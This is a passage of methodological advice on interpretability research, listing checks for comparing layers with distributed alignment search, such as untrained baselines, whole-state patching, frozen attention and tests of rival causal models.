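To compare layers, a researcher should use the same pairs, number of dimensions, objective and amount of training at each one. The following checks address the problems above:

1. Test the swaps on new words and templates, and report the IIA next to the score for making no swap.
2. Run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture.
3. Where the predicted answer is the source's own, report whole-state patching at every site. An effect of DAS where the whole has none is not evidence of use. With the attention check below, this takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no training.
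4. Freeze the attention patterns to see how much of the effect depends on changing them.
5. Repeat the search with an objective that does not reward ever larger effects, and from several random starts. If the order of the layers changes, the map depends on the search.
6. Compare the swapped activations with natural ones, including in directions that normally vary little.
7. Test rival causal models on pairs for which they predict different answers.
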